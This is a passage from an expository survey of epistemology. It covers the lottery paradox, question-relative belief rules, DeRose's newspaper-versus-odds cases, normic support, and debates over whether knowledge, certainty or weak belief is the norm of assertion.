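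Goodman and Salow find this odd. They prefer a stronger version of the rule, though they mostly set it aside for simplicity. The stronger version excludes an answer only if it is also at most 1 − *t* times as probable as some other answer. At *t* = 0.99, Alice could then hold no more than 10 tickets. For the 100 coins at *t* = 0.9, the range widens from 42–58 heads to 40–60. This change is sensible because no answer should be excluded just for being slightly less probable than the rest.

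Beliefs allowed under separate questions also do not combine. Suppose ten people each toss a fair coin, once per round, until it lands heads. If the question is about only one of them and *t* is 0.95, a person may believe that this one will get heads within five rounds. But the probability that all ten will do so is only 0.73, which is below *t*. Goodman and Salow calculate what a person may believe about the whole event under several questions.

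| Question | Total number of tails | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly will happen to each coin? | 0 to 18 | 1 to 19 |
| How many tails will there be in total? | 2 to 18 | 1 to 19 |
| How many rounds will it take? | 1 to 70 | 2 to 8 |

Asking directly about the number of rounds gives a much narrower range for that number, but a much wider one for the number of tails. No single question gives the narrowest range for both numbers.

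New evidence can also undermine a belief that it does not contradict. Someone who expects the first heads within seven tosses and then sees the first toss land tails should now expect heads by toss 8 rather than toss 7. Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, accept this and argue that it is common when people learn from chance events. They imagine someone trying to find out whether a bag holds more red balls than black by drawing balls and putting each one back. One more red ball may be just enough to justify believing that it does. A black ball on the next draw may then require giving up that belief, even though drawing a black ball is unsurprising when most of the balls are red.

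### Why the symmetry theorem does not apply

Douven and Williamson's theorem concerns conditions that still hold after any swap of equally probable possibilities, and conditions that depend on the question usually don't. Four coin tosses have 16 equally probable sequences, and "between one and three heads" is true in 14 of them, so its probability is 0.875. At *t* = 0.85, Goodman and Salow's rule permits believing this claim if the question is how many heads there will be.

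Swapping HHHH with HHTT throughout that statement gives a new statement that excludes HHTT and TTTT and is just as probable. But the new statement excludes only one of the six sequences with two heads, so it is not an answer to the question about the number of heads, and the rule does not permit believing it. The proof works only if the rule treats both statements alike, so it fails at this step.

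Some swaps do respect the question. Turning over all four coins, for example, exchanges the answers "one head" and "three heads" but leaves "between one and three heads" unchanged. These swaps produce no new beliefs that could lead to a contradiction. If the question is which of the 16 sequences will come up, every swap respects it, so the theorem applies in full and the person may believe only what is certain.

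### What a contrived grouping can justify

Smith imagines a yellow dot painted on one side of each coin, heads on some coins and tails on others. Suppose there are four coins, with dots on the heads sides of the first two and the tails sides of the last two. HHTT would then show four dots. If the question is how many dots will show, the rule permits believing that between one and three will. That belief rules out HHTT but allows HHHH, which shows two dots.

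Counting heads is one of eight such ways to group the results of four tosses. Each grouping rules out a different pair of opposite sequences, and together they rule out all 16. Kyburg's paradox therefore returns if a person can use all eight groupings and combine the conclusions.

Even a single set of dots causes a problem, because learning about the dots changes what the person may claim about the number of heads even though the dots don't affect how the coins land. With 100 coins, there seems to be as much reason to expect between 42 and 58 dots as between 42 and 58 heads. Suppose half the dots are on heads sides, and the person starts wondering about both numbers together. Smith calculates that Goodman and Salow's rule at 0.9 then permits only the belief that each number will be between 40 and 60.

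Smith also considers a lottery in which the organisers match each ticket to a sequence of 100 tosses. His ticket has a sequence with 59 heads, and his friend Bruce's has one with 58. If he believes that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, he seems to have a reason to pay Bruce to swap, but both tickets have the same chance of winning. One could reply that he should no longer hold that belief, because the question is now which ticket will win. Smith thinks this weakens the connection between justified belief and rational action. His own view permits no uncertain belief about the tosses, because no sequence needs more explanation than another, and so none is less normal.

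A person with enough freedom to choose the question could justify very large claims. If the question is "Is the winner between 1 and 990?", the answer "yes" is acceptable at *t* = 0.99, and a similar question could be asked about any other 990 tickets. Goodman and Salow's rule would then permit every statement that the threshold rule permits, but still none with a probability below *t*.

The odds rule has no such lower limit. At θ = 0.99, suppose a person treats tickets 1 to 100 as one answer and every other ticket as a separate answer. The first answer has a probability of 0.1, more than 99 times that of any other, so the rule discards all the others. Under the rule, the person should then believe that the winner is between 1 and 100, which is wrong nine times in ten. Grouping any other hundred tickets would lead to the same conclusion about those tickets, although the lottery is fair.

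### Evenness itself depends on the division

In the lottery and the coin tosses, the physical set-up makes the basic possibilities equally probable. Elsewhere, people may treat possibilities as equally probable only because they have no evidence that favours any of them. The principle of indifference recommends this, but its critics object that the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities.

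Suppose a person knows only that Chicago has between 10 and 10,000 piano tuners. If every whole number in that range is equally probable, "there are more than 1,000" has a probability of about 0.9. If the person instead gives equal probabilities to the ranges 10–100, 101–1,000 and 1,001–10,000, the same statement has a probability of 1/3. The person has no good reason to prefer the first division, so 0.9 is a weak basis for an assertion. The claim that 100 fair coins will land with 30 to 70 heads is much better supported, because anyone who tossed the coins many times would find it true almost every time.

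Goodman and Salow give a related reason for not ranking complete situations by their individual probabilities. Those probabilities depend on how finely one describes the situations, and natural descriptions often make them all equal. Nobody could then believe anything uncertain. Ranking the answers to a question avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the question.

### Choosing the question

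Goodman and Salow answer that context supplies the question. When people discuss Bjorn's weight, the question is how much he weighs, and when they discuss his temperature, it is what his temperature is. But they say that explaining how context does this is an urgent problem. They mention that perhaps no context supplies a question of the form "Is it true that *p*?", which would block the easiest route back to the threshold rule.

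Goodman and Salow also consider an approach that uses no question and instead compares situations separately in each respect, such as the accuracy of the scale and the accuracy of the thermometer. Bjorn could then know his approximate weight even if the thermometer was badly wrong. However, with hundreds of independent respects, this approach would let a person know that none of them is badly abnormal even when at least one probably is. Goodman and Salow do not decide between this approach and the one that uses a question.

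Another idea is to favour groupings that single out remarkable results. Dorr and colleagues discuss, but do not accept, a proposal that a true statement with a known high chance counts as knowledge if its falsity would be remarkable. A hundred heads in a row would be remarkable, unlike a mixed sequence such as HTTHTHHTTTH. But what counts as remarkable seems to depend on how people describe a sequence, since any mixed sequence would be a complete run of dots if the yellow dots were suitably placed.

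In conversation, a more practical limit is the question the hearer asks. A speaker who is asked "How many heads will there be?" cannot reasonably answer by counting dots or inventing a group of sequences. This limit excludes most contrived groupings, but it allows "Will ticket 7 win?", which is an ordinary question for a ticket holder. Under that question, both Leitgeb's rule and Goodman and Salow's permit believing that ticket 7 will lose, so neither explains why it would still seem wrong to tell the holder "It's a loser" before the draw.

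## Why long odds may not justify a flat assertion

Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 412 won the 1,000-ticket lottery. A reader can simply say "Ticket 412 won." Someone who knows only the odds seems unable to say "Ticket 7 lost" without adding "probably". Yet if the newspaper misprints one winning number in 500, the reader's statement is slightly less likely to be true (0.998) than the statement about ticket 7 (0.999).

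The reader can also say "Ticket 7 lost", but that is less puzzling, because the report makes it more probable than the odds alone did. Ticket 7 could have won only if the paper misprinted the number, and even then the winner could have been any ticket except 412. The chance that it was ticket 7 is about 2 in a million.

Ochoa Echeverria traces the puzzle to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who discussed it in 1968. In the best-known version, from DeRose's *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (1996), someone's only source for a basketball result is a morning paper that lists the Chicago Bulls as winners. Papers occasionally swap the two teams' scores, and DeRose thinks this is more likely than winning a lottery with 20 million tickets. But if someone asks whether the Bulls won, "Yes, they did" seems fine.

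DeRose rules out several simple explanations. The timing of the draw doesn't explain the problem, because "It's a loser" still seems wrong after the draw if the speaker hasn't heard the result. The size of the prize doesn't matter either. If one copy of a telephone directory contained a single letter "f" in unusual ink, nobody would care who had it, but an owner of a copy still could not say "Mine isn't the one." Having probabilities in mind is also not enough to make a flat assertion wrong. A colleague might remind the newspaper reader that papers sometimes make mistakes, add that the chance is tiny, and then ask about the game. DeRose would still answer "Yes, they won."

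### Lotteries with unequal chances

Making the chances unequal does not seem to remove the problem, which suggests that the even spread of probability does not cause it. If worn balls give the tickets chances of winning between 0.0009 and 0.0011, "Ticket 7 lost" seems no better to assert than when the chances were equal. Baumann (2020), in *DeRose on Lotteries*, remarks that nothing much changes if the tickets have different chances of winning. Even if ticket 7 had only a tenth of the chance of any other ticket, its holder would apparently still need to say "probably". Staffel's argument about weighted lotteries relied on the same intuition.

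In an even more uneven example from DeRose, a million people hold tickets, but there is a 0.99 probability that the machine will not pick up any ball, in which case nobody wins. Each ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance, so "nobody won" is far more probable than any other result. At θ = 0.9, both the odds rule and the stability rule permit believing that nobody won. But DeRose thinks a ticket holder still does not seem to know that the ticket will lose.

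A flat assertion can also be acceptable when the evidence is spread evenly. In another of DeRose's examples, a newspaper adopts a checking procedure that prevents most errors but reverses every score in one copy out of a million. Nobody can tell which copy it is, so each reader is equally likely to have it. DeRose expects readers to keep saying "The Bulls won" without a hedge, though they could not flatly say "My copy isn't the faulty one."

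| Statement | Basis | Spread of probability | Seems fine without a hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ticket 7 lost" | Odds | Even over 1,000 tickets | No |
| "Ticket 7 lost" | Odds | Ticket 7 has a tenth of the others' chance | No |
| "My ticket lost" | Odds | 0.99 that nobody won | No |
| "The Bulls won" | Newspaper report | Faulty copy equally likely to be any of a million | Yes |
| "My copy isn't the faulty one" | Odds | Faulty copy equally likely to be any of a million | No |

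According to these judgements, an even spread is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a flat assertion improper. In each improper case, the speaker has only odds to go on. But the judgements do not explain why odds should be a worse basis for assertion than a fallible report.

### Nothing distinguishes this ticket

In the 2004 book *Knowledge and Lotteries*, Hawthorne explains the reluctance by what he calls parity reasoning, which Hill and Schechter describe in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*. A person thinks of "ticket 7 lost" as ruling out one case from a set, and has no appreciably stronger reason to rule out that case than any other. It would be absurd to claim to know of every case that it does not obtain, so the person concludes that they do not know that ticket 7 lost.

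This fits how people talk about lotteries. They say that somebody has to win, and that it could just as well be this ticket. The argument for it applies Kyburg's reasoning to knowledge. If a person could know from the odds alone that each losing ticket had lost, they could combine this knowledge to work out which ticket had won, but nobody can do that from the odds.

Hill and Schechter reply, much as Kyburg did about acceptance, that the mistake is to combine the statements, because the small risks of error add up. A person might therefore know each statement without knowing that all of them are true. Hill and Schechter agree that parity reasoning probably explains why people hesitate, but they consider it a fallacy.

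Of the main explanations, this one depends most on evenness. The word "appreciably" allows for the small differences that worn balls cause, and in the lottery that probably has no winner, the tickets still have equal chances. The explanation has difficulty when ticket 7 has a tenth of the chance of any other ticket, because the speaker then has a stronger reason to think that ticket 7 lost. A defender could divide each of the other 999 tickets into ten imaginary parts. With ticket 7, that makes 9,991 equally probable cases, and parity reasoning applies again.

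But as Smith showed with the capital of Laos, this kind of division works for almost any uncertain statement, including one based on a newspaper report. Parity reasoning therefore also counts against "Ticket 412 won" if we allow such divisions, and fails to explain the uneven lottery if we don't. To treat the two statements differently, a defender would need Smith's idea that a report gives a kind of support that probability does not measure. The explanation would then depend on the kind of evidence, whether or not it is spread evenly.

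### No link between the belief and the fact

In a chapter of the collection edited by Douven, Nelkin argues that it is never rational to believe a statement solely because it has a high statistical probability. In her view, rational belief should guide people to the truth, so a believer must be able to suppose that the belief has a causal or explanatory connection to the fact. A newspaper report normally exists because of what happened, but the odds against ticket 7 would be the same whether it had won or lost.

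Her best evidence is what happens when a belief turns out to be false. If ticket 412 did not win, the newspaper reader has to give up something they relied on, such as the assumption that the paper printed the number correctly. Someone who believed that ticket 7 had lost and then learns that it won has no such assumption to give up, because they were right about the odds, and those odds did make losing very probable.

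DeRose's own explanation is similar. People deny that someone knows something when that person would have believed it even if it were false. Ticket 7's holder would have had the same belief about the odds if the ticket had won, whereas the newspaper would probably not have listed the Bulls as winners if they had lost. This also explains why a radio announcement makes such a difference, even though the announcer could have misread the number.

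Nelkin's condition cannot require a direct causal link between a belief and the fact it is about. DeRose points out that someone who has read in the paper that the Bulls won can flatly say that a neighbour's copy reports it too. The neighbour's copy did not cause the reader's belief, but both copies have a common cause, so the condition would have to count a common cause as a connection.

A larger problem is how much the thesis forbids. In the row of 1,000 fair coins, a person seems able to know that the tosser will never reach the last one, even though that claim rests entirely on the odds. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, reports Kyburg's example that the sun will rise tomorrow, though she wonders whether it resembles a claim about a lottery ticket. The coins are a harder case for Nelkin. She could reply that after 999 tails in a row, a person would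 start to doubt that the coins were fair, and so would have a belief to give up. But the person would doubt it because the run was so improbable, so the explanation still depends on probability.

Nelkin's thesis rules out asserting "ticket 7 lost" whether the ticket's chance of winning was 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, and whatever chances the other tickets had. It therefore doesn't depend on the chances being even.

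### What would need explaining

In *Between Probability and Certainty*, Smith develops a different account, starting from a concert attended by 100 people. The organisers sold only one ticket, so 99 people gatecrashed. Joe was there, and nothing else is known about him. The probability that he gatecrashed is 0.99, but most people would hesitate to tell his employer that he did, and courts would not normally rule against him on this evidence. A court might rule against him if a witness reported clearly seeing him climb the fence, although witnesses are probably wrong more than 1% of the time.

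Smith's explanation is that if Joe were innocent despite the witness's evidence, the witness would have to be lying or mistaken, or something else unusual would have to have happened. If the attendance figures were the only evidence, Joe's innocence would need no such explanation, since one person there was innocent and it could as easily have been Joe as anyone else.

Smith calls the stronger kind of support normic support. Evidence *E* normically supports a statement *P* if *E* being true and *P* false would require more explanation than both being true. "Normal" does not mean "frequent" here, since a ticket loses much more often than it wins, but nobody needs a special explanation of why ticket 7 won. If the newspaper reported that ticket 412 had won when another ticket had, there would have to be an explanation, such as a misprint.

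In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith adds support that does not rely on the conjunction principle, including an argument about surprise. If dice with 12, 10 and 6 sides land on 11, 7 and 4, the result had a probability of 1 in 720 but is not surprising. A person who is justified in believing something ought to be surprised if it is false, and on reflection a win for ticket 7 is no more surprising than a win for any other ticket.

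Another argument is that a justified belief should hold up at least a little against contrary evidence. Suppose someone believes that ticket 7 lost because of the odds, and then overhears a stranger saying that it won. That remark alone seems enough to justify believing that it won, so Smith concludes that the original belief was never justified.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose strangers name the winner 95 times in 100 and otherwise name another ticket at random. In the fair lottery, the remark raises the probability that ticket 7 won from 0.001 to 0.95, so a person who believed only what was highly probable would change their mind just as quickly. The even spread also matters. If ticket 7 had started with a tenth of the chance of any other ticket, the same remark would raise its probability only to about 0.66.

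Normic support does not require equal chances. If the unlikely ticket 7 won, its win would still need no special explanation. It is less clear how normic support applies to DeRose's lottery, which probably has no winner. A win there would call for an explanation if the machine is built to miss and only a fault could make it pick up a ball, but not if the machine simply has a 1 in 100 chance of picking one up. The verdict therefore depends on a judgement about what needs explaining, which the probabilities do not settle.

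Smith's account keeps the conjunction principle, but because normic support does not depend on probability, Smith must take seriously the idea that a person can be justified in believing something very unlikely. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, objects that in some cases the account looks either too sceptical or too externalist, in that it makes justification depend too much on facts outside the believer's mind. He proposes instead treating normality as a condition on knowledge and defining justification by its connection to knowledge. He argues that this explains the difference between reports and lottery odds equally well.

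### Abilities to know

Kelp also starts from knowledge. As Ochoa Echeverria explains his account, a person is in a position to justifiably believe a statement only if they can reach it by using an ability to know statements of that kind. Such an ability is a way of forming beliefs that tends to produce knowledge in suitable conditions, and that evolution or human design has established for this purpose. Eyesight in good light is one example. Inferring from the odds alone that a lottery ticket lost doesn't count as such an ability, although it nearly always gives a true belief. Ochoa Echeverria compares this inference to hitting an enormous target without any skill in archery.

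Kelp's account handles some variations well. If a reliable informant says that the organisers have rigged the draw against ticket 7, Kelp allows a person to believe that the ticket will lose, because the person can now come to know this from the informant.

Ochoa Echeverria objects that Kelp's account assumes what it should explain. On his account, people cannot know that ticket 7 lost because they have no ability to know such things. This does not explain why reading a newspaper gives knowledge while reasoning from much better odds does not. Of the non-probabilistic explanations she examines, she considers only Smith's suitable for this purpose. Evenness also has no special importance in Kelp's account, which excludes beliefs based on an unequal lottery for the same reason. The account therefore agrees with the intuitions about the test cases without explaining them.

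### The case for believing that the ticket lost

Many philosophers reject the assumption these explanations share. In *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, McGlynn defends the traditional view that a belief is justified if the evidence makes it likely enough, and argues that this gives a plausible account of lotteries. Hill and Schechter go further and are tempted to say that people can know a ticket will lose. They think people hesitate to call this knowledge partly because they compare it with clear examples, such as simple arithmetic or what is in front of them, and lottery beliefs don't resemble those.

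Nagel notes that philosophers do not agree on which view is intuitive. Most deny that anyone knows a lottery ticket has lost, but they disagree about whether believing this is rational, and in surveys most people have said that it is. Dorst, who helped devise the guessing formula, points out that "I think her ticket will lose" sounds reasonable. Nagel replies that "I think" is often a hedge, so the remark may only show that people accept a cautious statement.

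Hawthorne argues against relying on lottery beliefs in making decisions. Someone who takes it as settled that their ticket has lost could reason that they should sell it for a penny, since keeping it will bring nothing. This reasoning is obviously bad. Hill and Schechter answer that sensible decisions depend mainly on degrees of confidence. If the prize is $1,000, a 0.001 chance of winning it is worth about $1, so the holder should refuse the penny while still believing that the ticket lost. The reply seems right, but it means that the belief has little to do with the decision.

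Another proposal, from Thomas Kroedel, is that a justified belief is merely a permitted one. Kiesewetter discusses it in *Can the lottery paradox be solved by identifying epistemic justification with epistemic permissibility?* A person may be permitted to take either of two things but not both. Similarly, a person could be permitted to believe of any one ticket that it lost, but not to believe this of every ticket. Smith objects that whether a new belief is permitted would then depend on which others the person had already formed, even though the evidence for all of them is the same.

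If a speaker should assert only what they know, someone could reasonably believe that ticket 7 lost and still have to say "probably". So those who defend lottery beliefs as reasonable, but deny that such beliefs are knowledge, can accept the newspaper contrast.

### Ordinary claims about the future

If no one may flatly say "My ticket lost," many statements that people make without hesitation may also be ruled out. Baumann describes Jackie, who has little money and one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. She seems to know that she will not be able to afford a much bigger apartment any time soon. But she could afford one if she won the lottery, so if she knows that she will not be able to, it seems that she must also know that her ticket will not win.

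The same problem affects claims that involve no lottery. People say where they parked their car, although a few cars are stolen every day, and make plans for next month, although a few healthy people have sudden heart attacks. Smith discusses a more extreme example from Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. According to quantum physics, a dropped marble has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. If we think of this as a lottery with a huge number of tickets, "the marble will land on the floor" starts to look like a lottery statement.

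Raising the required probability does not help here, just as it did not help with Kyburg's paradox. Kelp (2017) points out in *Classical Invariantism and the Puzzle of Fallibilism* that no matter how strong the inductive grounds a theory requires for knowledge, some lottery beliefs rest on stronger ones.

Jackie's case is a particular problem for Smith's account. If her winning would need no special explanation, neither would her being able to afford a bigger apartment afterwards. So her evidence does not normically support the claim that she will not be able to afford one, however poor she is. Nelkin can say that Jackie's bank balance and salary are not merely statistical evidence. But the claim about the apartment also depends on her not winning, and her only evidence for that is the odds.

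Baumann lists four responses: denying that knowledge always extends to what obviously follows from it, denying that Jackie knows about the apartment, accepting that she knows the ticket will lose, or holding that the standard for "knowing" changes with the conversation. He defends the view that people can know that a lottery ticket will lose, and DeRose prefers the last response.

DeRose also gives an example that concerns speech directly. A speaker who owes a friend a large sum holds a lottery ticket, and the friend asks whether the speaker will be able to repay the loan this year. The speaker can answer "No, unless I've won the lottery," but a simple "No" is also acceptable. DeRose compares winning to the chance that an unknown millionaire will pick the speaker's name out of the phone book as sole heir. Speakers do not normally list such exceptions and could never list them all. If the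 friend asks instead whether the ticket has won, a simple "No" no longer seems acceptable, although the speaker's evidence is the same.

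## What ordinary speech shows about the norm of assertion

A norm of assertion should explain why DeRose's borrower can simply say "No" when asked about the loan but not when asked about the lottery ticket. Philosophers have proposed several norms that differ on what a speaker may say about a fair lottery, and they test these norms mainly against how people talk.

### The rival norms

The most widely discussed norm is Timothy Williamson's, which Benton quotes in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". The norm forbids asserting without knowledge but does not oblige anyone to say what they know. Williamson compares a speaker who breaks it to someone who gives orders without being in charge.

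Two other proposed norms are close to the knowledge norm. Willard-Kyle holds that being in a position to know is enough for assertion (van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*). Someone who has read that ticket 412 won but has never thought about ticket 7 is in a position to know that ticket 7 lost, though they don't yet know it. Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* (2020) defends a view similar to Jason Stanley's, on which speakers may assert only what is certain. Vollet thinks that the standard for certainty, unlike the standard for knowledge, varies with context.

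Benton also lists some weaker rivals. Matthew Weiner requires only that the statement be true. Jennifer Lackey requires that the statement be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if the speaker does not believe it, and Jonathan Kvanvig requires a justified belief. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) propose that speakers should say the strongest thing they believe about the question at issue. They think belief requires little, so a person can believe and assert something that is more likely false than true.

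| Norm | A speaker may assert a statement only if | Is "ticket 7 will lose" proper before a fair draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The speaker knows it | No, if the odds alone cannot give knowledge |
| Position to know | The speaker is in a position to know it | No, for the same reason |
| Certainty | It is certain by the standards of the context | No, unless those standards tolerate a 0.001 chance of error |
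| Truth | It is true | Yes, if ticket 7 does in fact lose |
| Reasonable belief | It is reasonable for the speaker to believe it | Yes, if high probability makes a belief reasonable |
| Weak belief | The speaker believes it, perhaps with little confidence | Yes, if the speaker believes it |

Most of these verdicts depend on a further assumption. Baumann thinks people can know that a lottery ticket will lose, so on his view even the knowledge norm permits saying so. Oddly, under the truth norm, a speaker who says of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose breaks the norm exactly once and cannot tell when.

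The norms also differ over speakers who do not believe what their evidence supports. Suppose a superstitious ticket holder knows the odds and cannot help believing that the ticket will win, but still tells a friend, "It will lose." Philosophers call such assertions selfless. Lackey's norm can permit them, but Williamson's, Kvanvig's, and Mandelkern and Dorst's cannot, because all three require belief. Defenders of the knowledge norm usually reply that such speakers do believe what they say, are not asserting it, or are asserting something else. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, argues that none of these replies works.

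### Denying knowledge in the same breath

"Ticket 7 will lose, but I don't know that it will" sounds wrong. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean, after G. E. Moore. The sentence does not contradict itself, and if the odds cannot give knowledge, a sentence of this form is true of 999 of the 1,000 tickets. It also makes sense after "if", as in "If ticket 7 will lose but I don't know it, I'm in for a disappointment."

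The knowledge norm explains why nobody should assert it:

1. Suppose that a speaker knows the whole sentence to be true. The speaker then knows its first half, that ticket 7 will lose.
2. The speaker also knows its second half, so the second half is true. But the second half is that the speaker does not know that ticket 7 will lose.
3. These two results contradict each other, so nobody can know the whole sentence, and under the knowledge norm nobody may assert it.

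Weaker norms have more trouble with this sentence. If a speaker in the fair lottery is certain of not knowing the result, the whole sentence is as probable as its first half, 0.999. A norm that permitted every sufficiently probable statement would therefore permit it.

Mandelkern and Dorst object that the knowledge norm cannot explain all Moorean sentences. In their example, a game-show contestant knows only that the Seven Years' War began in the 1700s, and the host insists on a guess. They think the contestant may say "The war started in 1760" and, if asked whether they know this, may answer "No." Yet it sounds wrong to say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." They argue that lack of knowledge cannot be the problem, because the contestant openly lacks knowledge when giving the plain answer too.

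Their other objection is that much weaker admissions of doubt sound just as bad. Examples are "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" and "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't." A norm that explained these in the same way would have to require near-perfect certainty, which people rarely have, even about everyday matters such as where they parked.

A certainty norm with varying standards seems to do better, since talk of betting one's life might raise the standard. But Mandelkern and Dorst reply that if mentioning certainty raised the standard so easily, it could do so mid-sentence. "Miriam lost, but I'm not absolutely certain of it" would then sound fine, because the second half would deny only an unusually high degree of certainty.

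Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain when they assert something. Orders seem to work similarly. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" also sounds wrong, although nobody thinks that people may give only orders they know others will obey. The pretence lasts only as long as the assertion, so the contestant can say that the war started in 1760 and then add, in a new sentence, that this is only a guess. Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they cannot explain why this requirement would exist.

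Benton and van Elswyk, who defend strong assertion against these arguments, disagree with the judgement about the game show. The people they asked preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760." They also object that a duty to act certain does not ensure that assertions are reliable. Some other norm would have to do that, and they think it must require knowledge.

The Moorean sentences give better evidence about how speakers present themselves than about what they must know. In *Representing knowledge*, van Elswyk even argues that a plain declarative sentence contains an unspoken "I know". Mandelkern and Dorst object that the contestant would then be claiming to know the date just after denying it. But both sides can agree that someone who flatly says "ticket 7 will lose" sounds surer than the odds warrant.

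### Asking how a speaker knows

People often respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know?", even if the speaker did not mention knowledge. Benton takes this as evidence that hearers expect speakers to know what they assert. He adds that "Do you know that?" is a more aggressive challenge, and that "You don't know that!" is more aggressive still because it flatly denies the speaker's authority.

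Someone who says that ticket 7 will lose a fair lottery can answer "How do you know?" only by citing the odds. A hearer could reply, "So you don't actually know," and many speakers would then weaken the claim to "Well, it almost certainly will." A newspaper reader who says that ticket 412 won can answer that it was in the paper, and the hearer would normally accept that.

Mandelkern and Dorst point out that it is not always appropriate to ask "How do you know?" Suppose Liam says he doesn't know what John will bring for dinner. Mark asks what he thinks, and Liam replies, "He'll get Indian. That's his favourite." It would be strange for Mark to ask how Liam knows. Benton and van Elswyk can explain this without giving up the knowledge norm, because the question assumes that Liam knows, and he has just said he doesn't.

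"Do you think that?" is an even stranger response to an assertion than "Do you know that?" Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that belief is the basic requirement, so questioning it amounts to an accusation, while knowledge is something extra that a hearer may ask about. But knowing something normally involves believing it, so a defender of the knowledge norm can say that a speaker who lacks even belief falls further short of the norm. That would also explain why asking about belief is more offensive.

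Mandelkern and Dorst argue more convincingly that a successful challenge to an assertion does little to show that the assertion was improper. If someone says where their car is, a hearer can reply "You don't know that!", since a thief could have taken it. But most philosophers do not conclude that the speaker should have kept quiet.

### Asking for an opinion

"What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" usually ask for the same thing, and someone who cannot answer says "I don't know" or "I can't say". Benton argues that both patterns make sense if speakers need knowledge to answer.

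But people also ask each other what they think. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine a primary election with five serious candidates. Someone asks Marta, who follows politics closely, what she thinks will happen, and she says "Joe will win." This seems normal, although nobody knows who will win. If she were asked what she was *certain* of, she could offer only dull facts, such as that the election will take place.

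Mandelkern and Dorst give two reasons to doubt that Marta's answer is short for "I think Joe will win." First, she can add "but I don't know" only if she includes "I think". Second, if someone asks what Mark thinks will happen, the reply "Joe will win" cannot mean that Mark thinks so. Benton and van Elswyk respond that a speaker may give a stronger answer than the question asks for, and that most of the people they consulted preferred the version with "I think".

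Even when asked "Which ticket do you think will win?", people are unlikely to flatly assert that a particular ticket will win a fair lottery. They will probably answer, "No idea, they all have the same chance." Marta can name Joe because she has some reason to prefer him to the other four.

Mandelkern and Dorst also argue from how people report assertions. If Liam says on the phone that John will bring Indian food, Mark can tell others that Liam *thinks* so, but it would be odd for Mark to report on that basis alone that Liam is certain or takes himself to know. Benton and van Elswyk reply that journalists often write that an expert "thinks" something without suggesting that the expert doesn't know it. The report that Liam thinks so would be true whether the norm of assertion is weak or requires knowledge, so it does not favour a weak norm. But the oddness of "Liam is certain" counts against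 a demanding certainty norm.

### Flat assertions with low probabilities

Mandelkern and Dorst's most direct evidence is flat assertions that seem acceptable even though the speaker is unsure. In one case, Miriam holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets. When Lucy asks whether she will start saving for retirement, Miriam says she has entered the lottery instead. "That's nuts," Lucy replies. "You're not going to win the lottery!"

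| Situation | Flat assertion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Miriam has 1 of 2,000 tickets | "You're not going to win the lottery!" | 0.9995 |
| John likes Indian food best, then Chinese, Thai and Italian | "He'll bring Indian" | 0.55 |
| 98 guests have accepted, and each has a 0.99 chance of coming | "Ninety-eight" | 0.37 |
| Claire has 500 of 2,000 tickets, and 1,500 colleagues have one each | "It'll be Claire" | 0.25 |

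Lucy's remark sounds much better than DeRose's "It's a loser", although both rest on long odds. One difference may be that Lucy is objecting to a bad plan, and Miriam knows that Lucy has no inside information about the draw. If someone asked Lucy whether a particular ticket had lost and she flatly said "Yes", they might assume she had seen the result.

Benton acknowledges that some people have no strong sense that lottery assertions are wrong, including the philosopher John Turri, who himself defends the knowledge norm. He therefore gives the lottery evidence less weight than the rest. That seems right, since Lucy's remark and DeRose's example support opposite conclusions.

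Mandelkern and Dorst also think that the odds alone do not determine what someone can properly say about a lottery. Two people may have the same credence that Miriam won't win, but if one thinks she won't and the other suspends judgement, only the first can properly say that she won't.

"It'll be Claire" is a greater challenge to the strong norms because it has only a 0.25 chance of being true. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that some readers will reject this example but agree with the others. The answer seems natural because the probabilities are very uneven: Claire is 500 times as likely to win as any of her colleagues. If 2,000 people held one ticket each, no similar answer would seem natural. "It'll be Miriam" would have a probability of 0.0005, and the speaker could not give a reason for choosing her.

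A small advantage would hardly help. If Claire had two tickets and 1,998 colleagues had one each, "It'll be Claire. She bought two tickets!" would sound like a joke. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for trading accuracy against informativeness reflects this difference. For naming Claire alone to be best, *J* must be at least about 20 when she has 500 tickets and at least about 10³⁵² when she has two.

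The example of the guests is less convincing than it looks. With 98 acceptances, the chance that everyone comes is 0.99⁹⁸, or 0.373, barely higher than the 0.370 chance that exactly 97 come. With 200 acceptances, the chance that everyone comes is only 0.13, about half the chance that exactly 198 do. "Two hundred" would still be the natural reply. This suggests that the speaker is giving the number of acceptances, which they know, rather than the most likely number of guests.

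### Predictions and guesses

Defenders of the knowledge norm can also say that many of these speakers are predicting or guessing rather than asserting. John Williams described someone who looks at the sky and firmly says "It will rain soon" without claiming to know it. Williams and Weiner used predictions of this kind against the knowledge norm. Benton (2012) argues in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions* that they are not counterexamples, and that even people who reject the norm can agree. Cariani distinguishes predictions that are also assertions from those that are not.

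Mandelkern and Dorst are willing to call some of these statements predictions, but they ask what separates predictions from assertions, apart from the norm in dispute. If an assertion is by definition a statement that requires knowledge, the knowledge norm is true but uninteresting. They prefer to study all declarative sentences that people use to communicate, because Moorean additions sound wrong with all of them.

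They also give examples about the past, which are harder to classify as predictions. Between the vote and the count, people can argue over who won just as they earlier argued over who would win. A parent may tell a child how the dinosaurs died out without being sure of the details. These examples support the view that flat assertions often rest on less than knowledge, although the parent may be speaking carelessly.

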